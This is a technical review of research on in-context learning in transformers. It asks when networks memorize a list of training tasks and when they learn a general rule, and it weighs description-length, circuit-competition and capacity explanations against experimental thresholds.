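Wurgaft and colleagues compared transformers with the two predictors in three settings. One is the urn task. Another is linear regression, where each task is a set of weights and the network sees example inputs with their noisy outputs before it predicts the output for a new input. The memorizing predictor averages the stored sets of weights, with more emphasis on those that fit the examples better. The generalizing predictor is ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty that shrinks the weights toward zero.

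The third setting is classification, where the network sees a row of noisy labeled items, then another noisy, unlabeled copy of one of them. The memorizing predictor ignores the context and compares the unlabeled copy with items stored from training, while the generalizing predictor copies the label from the most similar items in the context.

They trained small transformers on between 2² and 2¹² tasks, usually for 100,000 steps, and varied the context length, the number of dimensions and the width of the feedforward (MLP) layers. The networks ended up close to the memorizing predictor when there were few tasks and close to the generalizing predictor when there were many. With an intermediate number of tasks, the networks first approached the generalizing predictor and later reverted to memorizing.

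To estimate code lengths, Wurgaft and colleagues took the Python source of each predictor, removed the comments, and added any data it needs, such as the table of urns. They compressed the result with four strong compressors and used the smallest size. Random urns hardly compress, so the memorizing predictor's code grows roughly in proportion to the number of urns, while the other predictor's code stays the same size.

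Their model treats a network's output as a weighted average of the two predictors. The weight on the memorizing one is 1/(1 + e^(−η)), where η is the logarithm of the odds in its favour:

η = γ N^(1−α) ΔL − ΔK^β.

In this formula, N is the number of training steps, and ΔL is the generalizing predictor's average loss on the training tasks minus the memorizing predictor's. The last term stands for ln 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β), where K_M and K_G are the two code lengths. When α = 0, β = 1 and γ equals the amount of data in a step, η = 0 is the same as the two-part condition.

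The three parameters α, β and γ allow for departures from it. If α were 0.5, four times as many steps would count as only twice as much evidence. If β were 0.5, code lengths of 30,000 and 300 bits would count as 173 and 17. The parameter γ sets the overall rate at which evidence accumulates.

Wurgaft and colleagues fitted these three numbers separately for each of 72 combinations of task and network settings, each with 11 training runs. They fitted them on 80% of the pairings of training time and task diversity and checked the fit on the rest. On average, the model reached an R² of 0.97 in linear regression, an agreement of 0.92 in classification and a rank correlation of 0.97 in the urn task. The model doesn't cover the very beginning of training, when a network resembles neither predictor.

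Setting η to zero gives the step at which a network should revert to memorizing:

N* = [ΔK^β / (γ ΔL)]^(1/(1−α)).

Adding tasks raises the numerator and lowers ΔL, and the exponent is greater than one, so the time to revert should grow faster than the number of tasks. If ΔL is small enough, reversion may take too long to observe. The urn networks followed this prediction well up to 128 urns. For 256 and 512 urns, Wurgaft and colleagues gradually lowered the learning rate and trained for 2 million and 10 million steps, and the networks moved toward memorizing more slowly than the formula implied.

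Wider networks memorized more. The fits reflect this in β, which falls roughly exponentially as the MLP layers get wider. One interpretation is that a wide network can store a list more easily, even though the list has the same length in Python.

### Why networks keep the rule for so long

The fits suggest that training prefers short codes less strongly than the two-part code does, which counts every bit of code length in full. When Wurgaft and colleagues removed β and used the compressed lengths as they were, the model penalized complexity much more than the transformers did. When they removed α, the model memorized much too fast. So the delay in memorizing seems to come from the evidence term rather than a stronger preference for short codes, because a network extracts far less from each sequence than an ideal learner would.

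The gradual change supports the same conclusion. Listing 256 urns takes 28,672 bits, a penalty of about 19,900 in the natural-log units of η. The weight on the memorizing predictor goes from 1% to 99% as η rises by 9.2. If the penalty were the raw code length, nearly the entire switch would therefore happen while the evidence grew by about 0.05%. The transformers instead changed over a long stretch of training, which the model can reproduce only if the evidence and penalty terms are both much smaller.

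Cagnetta and Christensen provide better evidence that the sequences themselves were not in short supply. They studied the urn task under another name, with documents drawn from D topics, and asked how much data an optimal Bayesian learner needs before it can use the list. With K kinds of ball and N sequences of T draws, its average excess loss over the memorizing predictor is, to leading order,

D(K − 1) / (2NT).

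This is half the number of free proportions divided by the number of draws. They then trained one-layer transformers on fixed collections of sequences, and searched for the best network size, learning rate, batch size and training time. When they plotted the losses against NT/(DK), the number of draws per parameter of the urns, the curves for different numbers of urns and kinds of ball overlapped. The losses also fell at the Bayesian learner's rate, with no fitted parameters.

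The run with 256 urns and 6.4 million sequences supplies 400,000 draws per parameter. Cagnetta and Christensen's formula implies that an optimal learner would gain almost nothing from more draws. If the networks of Wurgaft and colleagues still favoured the rule, the likely causes are their small fixed size, their learning rate and the limited number of updates. The two experiments differ in several ways at once, so comparing them can't show which of these causes was responsible.

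Cagnetta and Christensen also explain, without measuring any code lengths, why the rule comes first. The add-one formula is a linear function of the counts, apart from the final normalization. They compare learning it to estimating a K × K table of coefficients, where K is the number of kinds of ball. The data this takes don't depend on the number of urns, D, while the data needed to learn the list grow with D. They conclude that the rule appears first if D is much larger than K/(2G), where G is the average amount, in nats, by which the rule beats a uniform guess. For eight kinds of ball and 128 draws, G is 0.29 and the threshold is about 14 urns.

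This account is closer to a description length than it may look, because it relies on the same ½ log₂ n bits per parameter. It implies the same dependence on evidence per task, and the same conclusion that a network will eventually learn the list unless something limits its size or training. Cagnetta and Christensen object to calling that outcome "memorizing" and prefer "specialised", because the predictor stores the urns and not the training sequences. Their objection is fair, since a hypothesis list also gives predictions for sequences that never appeared in training.

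### What the fit does not establish

A good fit with three adjustable numbers doesn't show that training minimizes bits. Within each of the 72 combinations, only the number of tasks, D, changes from run to run. The code length of the memorizing predictor is therefore an increasing function of D, and raising it to a fitted power makes it more flexible. Another quantity that grows with D, such as the number of stored parameters, might fit about as well. A sharper test would hold D fixed and change the code length of the list of urns, for example by generating the urns from a short pattern that a network could learn.

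Wurgaft and colleagues left out PyTorch, the software library that both predictors call, because it would add the same large constant to both code lengths without changing which predictor is more complex. That constant cancels in the difference between the raw lengths, but not once the lengths are raised to the power β. With β = 0.5, lengths of 30,000 and 300 bits give a difference of 156. Adding a million bits to both reduces the difference to 15. The value of β therefore depends partly on what is counted, and has no obvious meaning as a property of transformers.

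In three classification conditions, the estimated code lengths failed to predict what the transformers learned. When there were few tasks, the two predictors had nearly equal losses and their compressed code was about equally long, so the model favoured neither, but the transformers clearly memorized. Wurgaft and colleagues multiplied the length of the generalizing predictor's code by 5 in these conditions. The fit became good, although the model still underestimated memorizing in some cases. Copying a label from the context may be harder for a transformer than the length of the Python code suggests. But if the description language has to be corrected by hand, the compressed lengths can't be a general measure of what is simple for a network. Wurgaft and colleagues call their assumption of a simple relation between the two a crucial limitation.

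The model also has only two candidate predictors. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) compares four on sequences in which each symbol depends on the previous one. Two store the training tasks and two generalize. Within each pair, one predictor uses only the frequencies of single symbols, while the other also uses which symbol follows which.

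With few tasks, the predictor that stores single-symbol frequencies has a lower loss than the one that generalizes using pairs. As the number of tasks grows, the order reverses. Sequence length also matters, since the predictor that stores pairs gets close to its best performance after about 100 symbols, while the one that generalizes from pairs needs about 10,000 to come near it. A network that switches predictors may therefore be changing which statistics it uses as well as whether it stores tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues expect their model to extend easily to such cases but did not test this.

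### Complexity measured in the weights

Code length in Python may not reflect what is simple for a transformer. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a geometric measure of complexity, the local learning coefficient, λ. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics for models in which many parameter settings give the same function.

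If a network's weights can change in many directions with hardly any effect on the loss, the solution depends on few precise settings and λ is small. In an ordinary statistical model, where every parameter matters, λ is half the number of parameters. Carroll and colleagues estimated λ by sampling weights near those of a trained network and measuring the average increase in loss.

Their theory concerns a Bayesian learner over weights. For n samples, the log-odds in favour of ridge regression over the memorizing predictor are approximately

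(λ_M − λ_G) log n − (ℓ_G − ℓ_M) n,

where ℓ_G and ℓ_M are the average losses. The complexity term grows only with the logarithm of n, so a more accurate solution always wins eventually. If λ differs by 100 and the loss by 0.01, for example, the balance tips at about 117,000 samples.

This resembles the equation of Wurgaft and colleagues, except that the complexity penalty here grows with the data instead of staying constant. This is again because each parameter takes ½ log₂ n bits, so an urn would take about 3.5 × log₂ n bits instead of a fixed 112.

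Carroll and colleagues trained transformers with 2.65 million weights on 1 to 32,768 regression tasks, and on an unlimited supply. Networks trained on 16 to 128 tasks first approached ridge regression and then reverted to memorizing, while those trained on 362 or more stayed near ridge regression until training ended. The λ of the networks that memorized rose with the number of tasks. It overtook the λ of ridge regression at around the number of tasks where networks began to approach ridge regression before memorizing, as the theory requires.

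Above 32 tasks, however, λ stopped rising, although a list of 128 tasks is four times as long as a list of 32. Carroll and colleagues suspect that those networks only approximate the memorizing predictor. The plateau is a problem for the explanation, because the penalty was supposed to keep growing in this range. λ also can't be used to predict in advance what a network will do, because it depends on the architecture and can be measured only in a trained network, not in an idealized predictor.

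Like the two-part condition, the theory implies that ridge regression should always be replaced eventually. Carroll and colleagues could not determine why their high-diversity networks showed no sign of this. They mention several possible explanations, including limited capacity, too little training, a loss of the ability to learn, and a real difference between gradient descent and Bayesian inference.

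Wurgaft and colleagues found that regression networks with 256 and 512 tasks kept moving relatively closer to the memorizing predictor throughout training, which suggests that some were only slow to reach it. But with a constant learning rate, their networks often levelled off before reaching it. Lowering the rate during training sometimes fixed this. In one case it worked with 500 warm-up steps (an initial phase in which the learning rate rises) but failed with 5,000, so the outcome depends on details that neither theory includes.

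The geometric measure is itself a code length, as Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, prove. They construct a two-part code whose length exceeds the ideal by

λ log n − (m − 1) log log n,

plus a bounded amount, where m is a second geometric quantity. Their code gives the shortest codewords to the distributions that take up the most volume in the space of weights. The network's architecture thus serves as the description language, and a solution is simple in that language if a large share of all weight settings produce it.

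The proof assumes independent data and a network that can represent their distribution exactly. Urdshals and colleagues also compared λ with how coarsely they could store the weights of Pythia language models, with up to 6.9 billion parameters, before the loss rose too far. The relation was close to linear over a large part of training. A better version of the urn calculation would therefore use the number of bits that a list takes up in a network's weights. Nobody has a formula for that number, and the levelling-off above 32 tasks suggests that it isn't proportional to the number of tasks.

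### What next-token training compresses

*In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor* (Elmoznino, Marty et al., 2024) derives a preference for simplicity from the training objective. The log loss, summed over a sequence, is the length of a prequential code. A sequence model infers a model of the data from its context and uses it to predict the next item, so the code is shorter when the network arrives at a good model sooner. Simple models take fewer observations to infer. Minimizing this loss should therefore produce networks that infer simple models when the data allow it.

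To test this, they trained some networks in the usual way, to predict a new data point, and others to reproduce a point already in the context. With short contexts, the second group fitted overly complicated curves and predicted new points worse. With long contexts, the two groups did equally well. On the code-breaking game Mastermind, training a separate network on each dataset in the ordinary way worked better than either group once there was enough data, so the training objective alone doesn't guarantee a good learner.

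The simplicity in this argument belongs to the model inferred from the context. The question about rules and lists concerns the network that does the inferring. In the notation of Elmoznino and colleagues, a full description of a dataset takes

L_preq(D; T) + K(T)

bits, where D is now the dataset, T is the learner, and K(T) is its Kolmogorov complexity. Next-token training minimizes only L_preq. Elmoznino and colleagues recognize this, and argue that K(T) is negligible when T is a short program such as gradient descent, and that training on many datasets keeps T from memorizing any single one. Neither argument rules out a list of tasks. In the urn example, L_preq includes 13.3 bits for learning the urn if the network uses the add-one formula, but no more than 8 if it stores the 256 urns. The list wins on the loss alone, whatever the number of sequences per urn.

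Wurgaft and colleagues cite this work as support for a trade-off between loss and complexity in pretraining. It supports such a trade-off only if something other than the loss keeps K(T) small, such as the architecture or the way gradient descent searches. Elmoznino and colleagues suggest adding another level of training to minimize the learner's own complexity. This extra level would be unnecessary if next-token training already minimized that complexity.

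They also tested GPT-4, a language model from 2023, on Mastermind. It predicted the answers worse than a baseline that used only how often each answer had occurred so far. One old model's result on one game is little evidence about current systems, but it illustrates that a model can reach a low loss on varied training data without learning a general inference procedure.

### The rule as an unfinished list

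The order in which networks learn the two predictors may be unrelated to the length of the predictors' code. In *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, Turnbull and Simon (2026) studied linear regression with kernel machines, which are much simpler learners that fit a weighted sum of fixed features. Kernel machines learn the parts of a function in order of polynomial degree, lowest first.

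When Turnbull and Simon broke the memorizing predictor into parts of this kind, the low-degree parts depended on the mean and covariance of the training tasks, and the higher-degree parts depended on finer statistics of those tasks. The sum of the parts up to degree three was approximately ridge regression. On this account, a learner that generalizes has learned only part of the memorizing predictor and will learn the rest with more data.

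In an example with 16 tasks, the error on new tasks fell and then rose as the number of training sequences increased. The theory predicted this curve closely up to 50,000 sequences, the most that could be tested. The features were fixed from the start, so no circuit for ridge regression formed or competed with another.

Transformers might behave differently because they can learn new features. Turnbull and Simon tested them by removing the higher-order statistics of the training tasks while keeping the number of tasks the same. This makes the set look more like a sample from a Gaussian distribution. The transformers then took substantially longer to memorize. Turnbull and Simon conclude that generalization depends on how Gaussian the tasks are rather than how many there are.

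Listing the same number of tasks takes about the same number of bits, so code length alone doesn't predict this delay. The two-part condition could still be consistent with the delay if the change also reduced δ, the bits saved per sequence, but that would have to be measured.

In both the regression and the urn experiments, the rule that is short to write also has a low degree, so the two explanations usually predict the same order. They would predict different orders for a rule such as "the next digit is 1 if the context contains an odd number of 1s". This rule takes one line of code, but as a polynomial its degree equals the length of the context.

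## Experiments that vary the number of training tasks

Networks tend to use the list when there are few training tasks and the rule when there are many, as a preference for short codes would imply. But counting bits often can't explain the number of tasks at which they switch.

### The regression threshold

Most of this work goes back to a linear regression experiment that Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) reported in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. They drew M tasks, each a set of eight weights from a standard normal distribution, and kept them fixed. For every training sequence they picked one of the M tasks at random and generated 16 new inputs of eight numbers each. The output for an input was the weighted sum of its numbers, plus noise with a variance of 0.25. A transformer with eight layers had to predict each output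 from its input and the earlier pairs in the sequence. It trained for 500,000 steps with 256 sequences per step, so it saw 128 million sequences regardless of M. Because every sequence had new inputs and noise, the network could memorize tasks but gained nothing from memorizing sequences.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the network's error closely matched that of the memorizing predictor, and on new tasks it did much worse than ridge regression, the generalizing predictor. As the number of tasks grew further, the network moved gradually toward ridge regression. Its training loss was then higher than the memorizing predictor's, but its error on new tasks was far lower. Raventós and colleagues call this behaviour non-Bayesian because it departs from the posterior under the training tasks. The network's predictions are still close to the Bayesian answer for the normal distribution that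 the tasks came from.

The change was gradual, with no obvious threshold, so they tested the effect of more data by raising the batch size from 256 to 512 and then to 1,024 while keeping M fixed. The extra data moved the network closer to the memorizing predictor up to 2^14 = 16,384 tasks, but closer to ridge regression from 2^15 = 32,768 tasks on. The second result is unexpected, because more sequences per task should make memorizing easier. Doubling the number of steps instead of the batch size gave the same threshold.

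According to the two-part condition, the list should do better than ridge regression on both sides of this threshold. Ridge regression must learn the eight weights from the sequence, which takes 22.2 more bits than predicting with known weights (the average of ½ log₂ det(I + XᵀX/0.25) over random 16 × 8 input matrices X). Finding the right task in a list takes at most log₂ M bits, and listing each task takes 128 bits at 16 bits per weight.

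| Tasks | Bits saved per sequence, at least | Sequences per task to break even | Sequences per task in the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 16.2 | 8 | 2,000,000 |
| 1,024 | 12.2 | 11 | 125,000 |
| 16,384 | 8.2 | 16 | 7,813 |
| 32,768 | 7.2 | 18 | 3,906 |
| 1,048,576 | 2.2 | 59 | 122 |

The second column is converted from the squared error that the networks were trained to minimize, so the exact figures don't matter much. But just above the threshold, each task had about 200 times as many sequences as the list needs, and even with a million tasks, each would have had enough. The two-part condition is also wrong about the direction of the effect, since it implies that more data per task always helps the list, but above the threshold more data helped the rule.

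One explanation is that the networks had not trained for long enough. Raventós and colleagues tested this with a smaller transformer, whose threshold lay between 2^11 and 2^12 tasks. They trained it for two million steps at a batch size of 512, which gives 250,000 sequences per task when there are 4,096 tasks. The threshold did not move. Below it, the distance to ridge regression first shrank and then grew again. Up to about 1,000 tasks, the step at which the distance began to grow rose with M^0.47, where M is the number of tasks. If this pattern had continued, the growth would have begun only about twice as late with 4,096 tasks as with 1,024. Instead, with 4,096 tasks, the distance kept falling until training ended.

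This is good evidence that slowness isn't the whole explanation, but the result could still depend on the training schedule. The learning rate rose for the first half of each run and then fell. In Wurgaft and colleagues' experiments, a warm-up of only 5,000 steps kept one network from reverting to the list.

Adding weight decay, which penalizes large weights, lowered the threshold but also made the predictions worse. Making the small transformer wider or deeper raised the threshold, as one would expect if storing a list takes room, but making the eight-layer transformer wider had no effect. Networks trained on many tasks ended up in the same region of low loss as a network trained on an unlimited supply of tasks. A barrier of high loss separated both from networks trained on fewer than 2^13 tasks. Gradient descent might therefore have no easy path from the rule to the list, even where the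 list has the lower loss.

Nor does the network above the threshold seem to be using a list with blurred entries. Raventós and colleagues replaced each task in the memorizing predictor with a small cloud of similar tasks, and chose the size of the clouds that worked best on new tasks. The transformer still did better. (This doesn't test Turnbull and Simon's idea of the rule as an unfinished list, because dropping the high-degree terms is a different operation from blurring.)

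### A race between circuits

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* provides the clearest evidence of what can set such a threshold. Gibson, Cui and Reddy trained a two-layer transformer on sequences from K Markov chains, each a table of probabilities for moving between ten states. They varied K and the training time but kept the network and the distribution of chains the same. They compared the networks with four predictors. Every network first learned the predictor that uses only how often each symbol appears in the sequence. With fewer than about 94 chains, the network then began to store the chains. With more, it switched abruptly to counting which symbol follows which, a rule that also works for new chains.

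They explain the figure of 94 as the result of competition between two parts of the network, one that counts pairs and one that stores chains. The counting part takes about the same number of steps to form however many chains there are, but storing chains takes longer when there are more of them. Whichever part gets ahead makes better predictions, so training gives it more influence over the output, and the other part then receives weaker corrections. Among 64 networks trained near the threshold that differed only in their random starting weights, some formed the counting circuit early and the others had not formed it after 50,000 steps.

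One test of this account scaled down the training signal to the attention that the counting circuit needs, without changing what the network could compute. The threshold roughly doubled. The data, the architecture and the length of both codes did not change, so a break-even point between code lengths would not have moved. The lower threshold therefore depends on training dynamics. Another test sped up memorizing by giving a later layer the identity of the chain, and the threshold rose about tenfold. This intervention changes the problem, however, since the network no longer has to work out which chain it is seeing.

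It also determines only which code comes first. Between 94 chains and a second threshold of about 7,000, the networks that had learned to count pairs went back to storing chains if training continued. The time before they did so grew roughly as 1/(7,000 − K)², so it was about 36 times longer for 6,000 chains than for 1,000. The two-part condition implies a factor of only about six, since there are six times as many chains to list and identifying one of them takes just 2.6 bits more. A time that grows without limit near some value of K suggests that the network is running out of capacity. But the figure of 7,000 is an extrapolation, and a second estimate, from the share of chains that the networks had memorized, gives about 5,000.

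The circuits suggest where the network runs out of capacity. The network applies the rule with an induction head, a pair of attention layers that finds earlier occurrences of the current symbol and averages what came after them. It uses the list by turning each pair of neighbouring symbols into a vector and averaging these vectors over the sequence, which gives a "task vector" that identifies the chain. A final block, the decoder, converts the task vector and the current symbol into a prediction. When Gibson, Cui and Reddy replaced the task vector with one from a different chain, the network made predictions for that chain.

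In a simplified model of this second circuit, removing one hidden layer from the decoder cut the number of chains the model could handle by a factor of ten, while making the encoder deeper had almost no effect. The upper threshold therefore seems to depend on how many tables of probabilities the decoder can produce, and 7,000 chains contain 630,000 free probabilities.

The same circuit can also generalize to new chains without an induction head. This happens when the task vector is large enough to hold all the pair frequencies and there are very many training chains, because the decoder then learns to read the frequencies from the vector. With few training chains, the network stores the chains themselves, even when the vector has enough room for the frequencies. The type of circuit therefore doesn't determine whether a network has stored a list of chains or learned a general rule.

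### Number of tasks and data per task

In all these experiments the total amount of data was fixed or grew with training time, so adding tasks left less data for each. Under the two-part condition, the switch depends mainly on the amount of data per task.

Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) tried to separate the two in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*. In their main test, three common Markov chains with six states supplied 90% of the sequences, and 2^m rare chains shared the remaining 10%. After 30,000 steps, they measured whether the network's predictions were closer to those of the memorizing predictor or the generalizing one. They first changed only the network's width, the number of values it uses to represent each token.

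| Width | m at the switch | Rare chains |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 5.0 | 32 |
| 64 | 6.4 | 84 |
| 128 | 7.2 | 147 |
| 256 | 8.3 | 315 |
| 512 | 8.6 | 388 |

Wider networks kept using the list for longer, but the effect was weak. A network 16 times as wide has roughly 256 times as many weights, yet its switching point was only 12 times as high. If storage had been the main limit, the switching point should have risen much more.

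They then kept the width at 128 and gave each rare chain a fixed share of the data, regardless of how many rare chains there were. The network stayed closer to the memorizing predictor with 4, 16, 64 and 256 rare chains, whereas it had already switched to the rule when 256 chains shared 10% of the data. Yan and colleagues conclude that the network switches because each task gets less data, not because there are more tasks.

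One of their own runs suggests this conclusion is too strong. Extending the test to 1,024 rare chains would have needed 160% of the data, so they gave these chains 80% instead, and the network used the rule. Each chain had the same share of the data as it would if 128 chains divided 10%. In that case, a network of this width is just short of switching from the list to the rule, which it does at about 147 chains. With equal data per chain, eight times as many chains therefore produced the opposite result. The comparison isn't clean, because the common chains' share of the data also fell from 90% to 20%, but it suggests that the total length of the list matters as well as the amount of data for each entry.

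The experiment also shows that a network can contain both codes. Yan and colleagues removed the few directions that encode the three common chains from the network's activations. On those chains, performance fell by more than the entire benefit of the context, but new chains lost only 13% of that benefit. Removing another small set of directions, nearly at right angles to the first, eliminated almost all the benefit for new chains and about 2% for the common ones. The two-part condition implies this split if it is applied to each task separately. A task is listed individually if it occurs often enough to justify its own entry, and the general rule covers the rest.

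### When more data brings the list back

Cagnetta and Christensen derived the switching points for the urn task from the data alone. For D urns, K kinds of ball and N training sequences of T draws, the list should take over when the number of draws exceeds the number of proportions to learn:

N × T > D × K.

The rule should arrive much earlier, at

N ≈ K² / (2TG),

where G is again the rule's average advantage over a uniform guess. With 32 kinds of ball and 128 draws, G is about 0.23, so the rule should appear after roughly 17 sequences. The list should follow at around 128 sequences if there are 512 urns, and at around 256 if there are 1,024. These are orders of magnitude and not exact switching points, but they show how the period in which the rule dominates gets longer in proportion to the number of urns.

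The carefully tuned transformers followed both formulas as K, D, T and N varied. The loss on new urns fell, then rose steeply when the number of draws reached D × K, even with enough urns for the rule to appear first.

Raventós and colleagues found the opposite above their threshold, where more data made the network follow the rule more closely. The tasks, depths and training schedules all differ, so it is uncertain which difference is responsible. The most likely explanation is the exception that Cagnetta and Christensen allow for, in which something limits the network or its training. Raventós and colleagues used the same network for every number of tasks, and its size or training schedule may have kept it from learning a list of more than 16,384 tasks.

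The urn results also show that the list isn't always hard to find. The transformers needed a number of sequences proportional to D, as an ideal Bayesian learner does, whereas a classical method that recovers the urns from how often kinds of ball occur together needs a number that grows with the square of D.

The two-part condition therefore works best for well-tuned networks with spare capacity, where it correctly relates the choice of code to the data per task. It fails for the first threshold in the Markov chains, which moved when only the speed of learning changed. For the regression threshold, a limit on the network's storage and a failure of gradient descent to reach the list each fit the evidence better than code length does.

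### Models simple enough to solve

Some theorists replace the transformer with linear attention, which has no softmax or feedforward layers, so that they can calculate the model's errors exactly. *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention* (Lu, Letey and colleagues, 2025) does this for regression with d weights per task. The context length and the number of tasks grow in proportion to d, and the number of training sequences grows with d². As the ratio of tasks to dimensions rises, the model goes from doing well only on its training tasks to doing well on new ones. The paper reports that the same scaling holds for full transformers.

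Raventós and colleagues had already seen a similar pattern. Their threshold was about 2^14, 2^15 and 2^16 tasks for regression problems with 8, 16 and 32 weights, or 2,048 tasks per dimension in each case. They kept the signal-to-noise ratio fixed and set the context length to twice the number of weights. The threshold therefore grew linearly with the dimension, whereas the number of tasks needed to cover the space evenly grows exponentially. In the theory of Lu and colleagues, the threshold is also proportional to the dimension d, but it is comparable to d itself rather than about 2,000 times larger.

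The cause is probably different as well. The model that Lu and colleagues solve has a single table of d(d + 1) trainable numbers, however many tasks there are. For d = 100 that is 10,100 numbers, while a list of 1,000 tasks needs 100,000. The model can't store such a list, and Cagnetta and Christensen give this as the reason it never switches from the rule back to the list when it gets more data. But it can learn which directions the training tasks occupy. Fewer than d tasks leave some directions empty, and nothing in training teaches the model to respond to them. This threshold depends on whether the tasks cover every direction, and comparing code lengths adds little to this explanation.

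Bai and Huang (2026), in *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, calculated the whole course of training for a similar model of finite size. With ten weights per task and ten training sequences, the training error fell almost to zero while the error on new tasks rose. With 100 sequences, the error on new tasks fell throughout. Each sequence has its own task, so what they describe as the effect of task diversity can't be separated from the effect of more data. Ordinary overfitting would produce the same curves, since ten sequences only weakly constrain the model's 110 trainable parameters. And because no task occurs twice, listing the tasks would never shorten the overall description of the data. The result is therefore no evidence about the choice between a list and a rule.

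The architecture can determine which code does better on the same data. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (Gu, Xu and Zdeborová, 2026) compares two models trained on the same fixed pool of regression tasks, in which the relation between inputs and outputs is curved. The first model passes the inputs through a large set of fixed nonlinear features before the attention layer, and the second learns a nonlinear function that it applies after the attention layer. The first had lower error on training tasks when the pool was small and the data plentiful. The second usually needed fewer sequences to reach a low error. The context length it needed also grew only in proportion to d, while the first needed a context length that grew as d^k to learn a component of degree k. A description length measured in Python would be the same for both models, so it couldn't predict these differences.

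### One family at a time

Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* that "diversity" has two meanings in this literature. It can mean the number of tasks from one family, such as linear regressions with different weights, or the number of different families. Nearly all the experiments above vary only the first.

Kwon and colleagues studied an intermediate case, drawing the weights from several distributions, each confined to its own small set of directions, with some directions common to all. After training, linear attention worked on new tasks in any combination of the training directions, even combinations that had zero probability in training. For weights outside these combinations, its error grew with their angle from the training directions. The model had learned a rule, since it handled tasks absent from training, but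 the rule included an assumption about where the weights could lie.

The regression networks of Raventós and colleagues have a similar limitation. Ridge regression, with a penalty that depends on the noise, is the right rule for weights from a normal distribution. When Raventós and colleagues drew the weights from a Laplace distribution instead, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, networks with enough training tasks learned the best predictor for that distribution. Each of these networks learned the right formula for one prior, whereas a general updater would take the prior as an input. None of the experiments tested whether a single network could do that.

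The description-length argument gives no reason to expect a general inference procedure in these experiments, because such a procedure would replace only one formula when all the tasks come from one family. The shortest code for a network trained only on linear regression is therefore a formula for linear regression, however many tasks the training set contains.

Mixing families does change how networks learn. Kwon and colleagues reproduced an earlier finding that a transformer trained on three kinds of regression at once gets past the initial plateau in its loss sooner than one trained on any single kind. In their own model, the network spends the plateau learning the directions that the distributions share, then learns the remaining directions quickly. So some of what a network learns can be shared across families. But the earlier drop in loss is equally compatible with one procedure for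 all three kinds of regression and with three formulas that share some parts.

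## Networks trained on more datasets than they could store

A network trained on a fixed set of tasks can often store a list of them. If every training sequence comes from a new task, there are soon more tasks than the network can store, so it must do something other than store answers.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimated how much a network can store by training GPT-style transformers on uniformly random data. Such data contain no pattern, so a network can predict them better than chance only by storing them. As the datasets grew, the stored amount levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied a similar method to another family of small transformers and got only 0.78 to 0.83 bits per parameter, while *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) puts published estimates at 2 to 4 bits.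 Since 3.6 is near the top of these estimates, using it favours memorization as an explanation.

### Small networks checked against exact posteriors

Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, 2025) built tasks, which they call Bayesian wind tunnels, that have an exact posterior they could calculate and far too many hypotheses for a network to store. In one task, each sequence comes from a new random bijection, a rule that assigns a different output to each of 20 inputs. A transformer with 2.67 million parameters receives input–output pairs one at a time and predicts the output for each new input. The correct prediction gives equal probability to every output that has not yet appeared, so after k pairs the remaining uncertainty is log₂(20 − k) bits. On 2,000 new bijections, the uncertainty of the network's predictions differed from the exact value by 0.003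 bits on average. Different predictions can be equally uncertain, so Agarwal and colleagues also compared the full predicted and exact distributions, which were nearly identical.

There are 20! bijections, or about 2.4 × 10^18, and writing one down takes 61 bits. Training ran for 150,000 steps with 64 sequences each, for a total of 9.6 million bijections. The network could store about 9.6 million bits, or one bit per bijection. The paper also gives a figure of 100,000 training samples, which the network could have stored, with 96 bits available for each. The accuracy on new bijections is better evidence that the network didn't store a list, because it doesn't depend on either figure. After six pairs from a new bijection, a list of 9.6 million others would probably contain none that fits.

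The posterior map is smaller than the number of bijections suggests, though, because the posterior depends only on which outputs have already appeared. There are 1,048,575 possible sets of these, excluding the full set. A table with 20 bits for each set would take 21 million bits, only about twice what the network could store. A formula is far shorter. If the symbols are numbered from 0 to 19 and `s` is the list of outputs so far, `lambda s:[(i not in s)/(20-len(s)) for i in range(20)]` gives all 20 probabilities in 54 characters. Like the rule of succession, this formula is useless for other problems. A network can therefore match this posterior almost perfectly without containing anything like a general updater.

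Another of the tasks comes closer to requiring a general inference procedure, because the network receives a description of the hypotheses along with the data. A hidden Markov model is a chain of hidden states, each of which produces a visible symbol. This task uses five states and five symbols, and each sequence starts with a header that encodes a new set of probabilities for moving between states and producing each symbol. Exact inference uses the same kind of message passing as for the chain of switches, but carries five numbers from step to step instead of two. A transformer with 2.68 million parameters, trained on sequences of 20 observations, had an average error of 0.000075 bits. It had learned to use whatever probabilities the header supplied, whereas the regression networks of Raventós and colleagues each learned a formula for one prior.

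Agarwal and colleagues then tested the network on longer sequences. The error rose to 0.0125 bits with 30 observations and 0.029 bits with 50. The error at 50 observations is almost 400 times the error at the training length, but it is still small compared with the maximum uncertainty about five states, which is 2.3 bits. The error grew smoothly, with no jump after the twentieth observation, and they take this as strong evidence that the network uses a recursive algorithm that works the same way at every position.

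A second network, which had no attention in its top two layers, had an error of only 0.0016 bits at the training length of 20 observations. Its error rose to 0.56 bits with 30 observations and 1.79 bits with 50. Tests at the training length alone would have suggested that both networks had learned to do the inference.

Even the tests on longer sequences don't show that the networks compute a full recursion. In chains with randomly drawn probabilities like these, the influence of an old observation roughly halves with each step, so only about a thousandth remains after ten steps. A rule that used just the last ten or so observations would therefore be nearly exact at any length. Chains that rarely change state would be a harder test, because old observations matter for much longer.

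Agarwal and colleagues also compared four architectures, including an LSTM (an older kind of recurrent network), Mamba (a newer kind in which the current input controls how the memory changes), and an MLP (a plain feedforward network). In the recall task, the network must retrieve the symbol paired with a given cue earlier in the sequence.

| Architecture | Bijections (error in bits) | Hidden Markov models (error in bits) | Recall (correct) |
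|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
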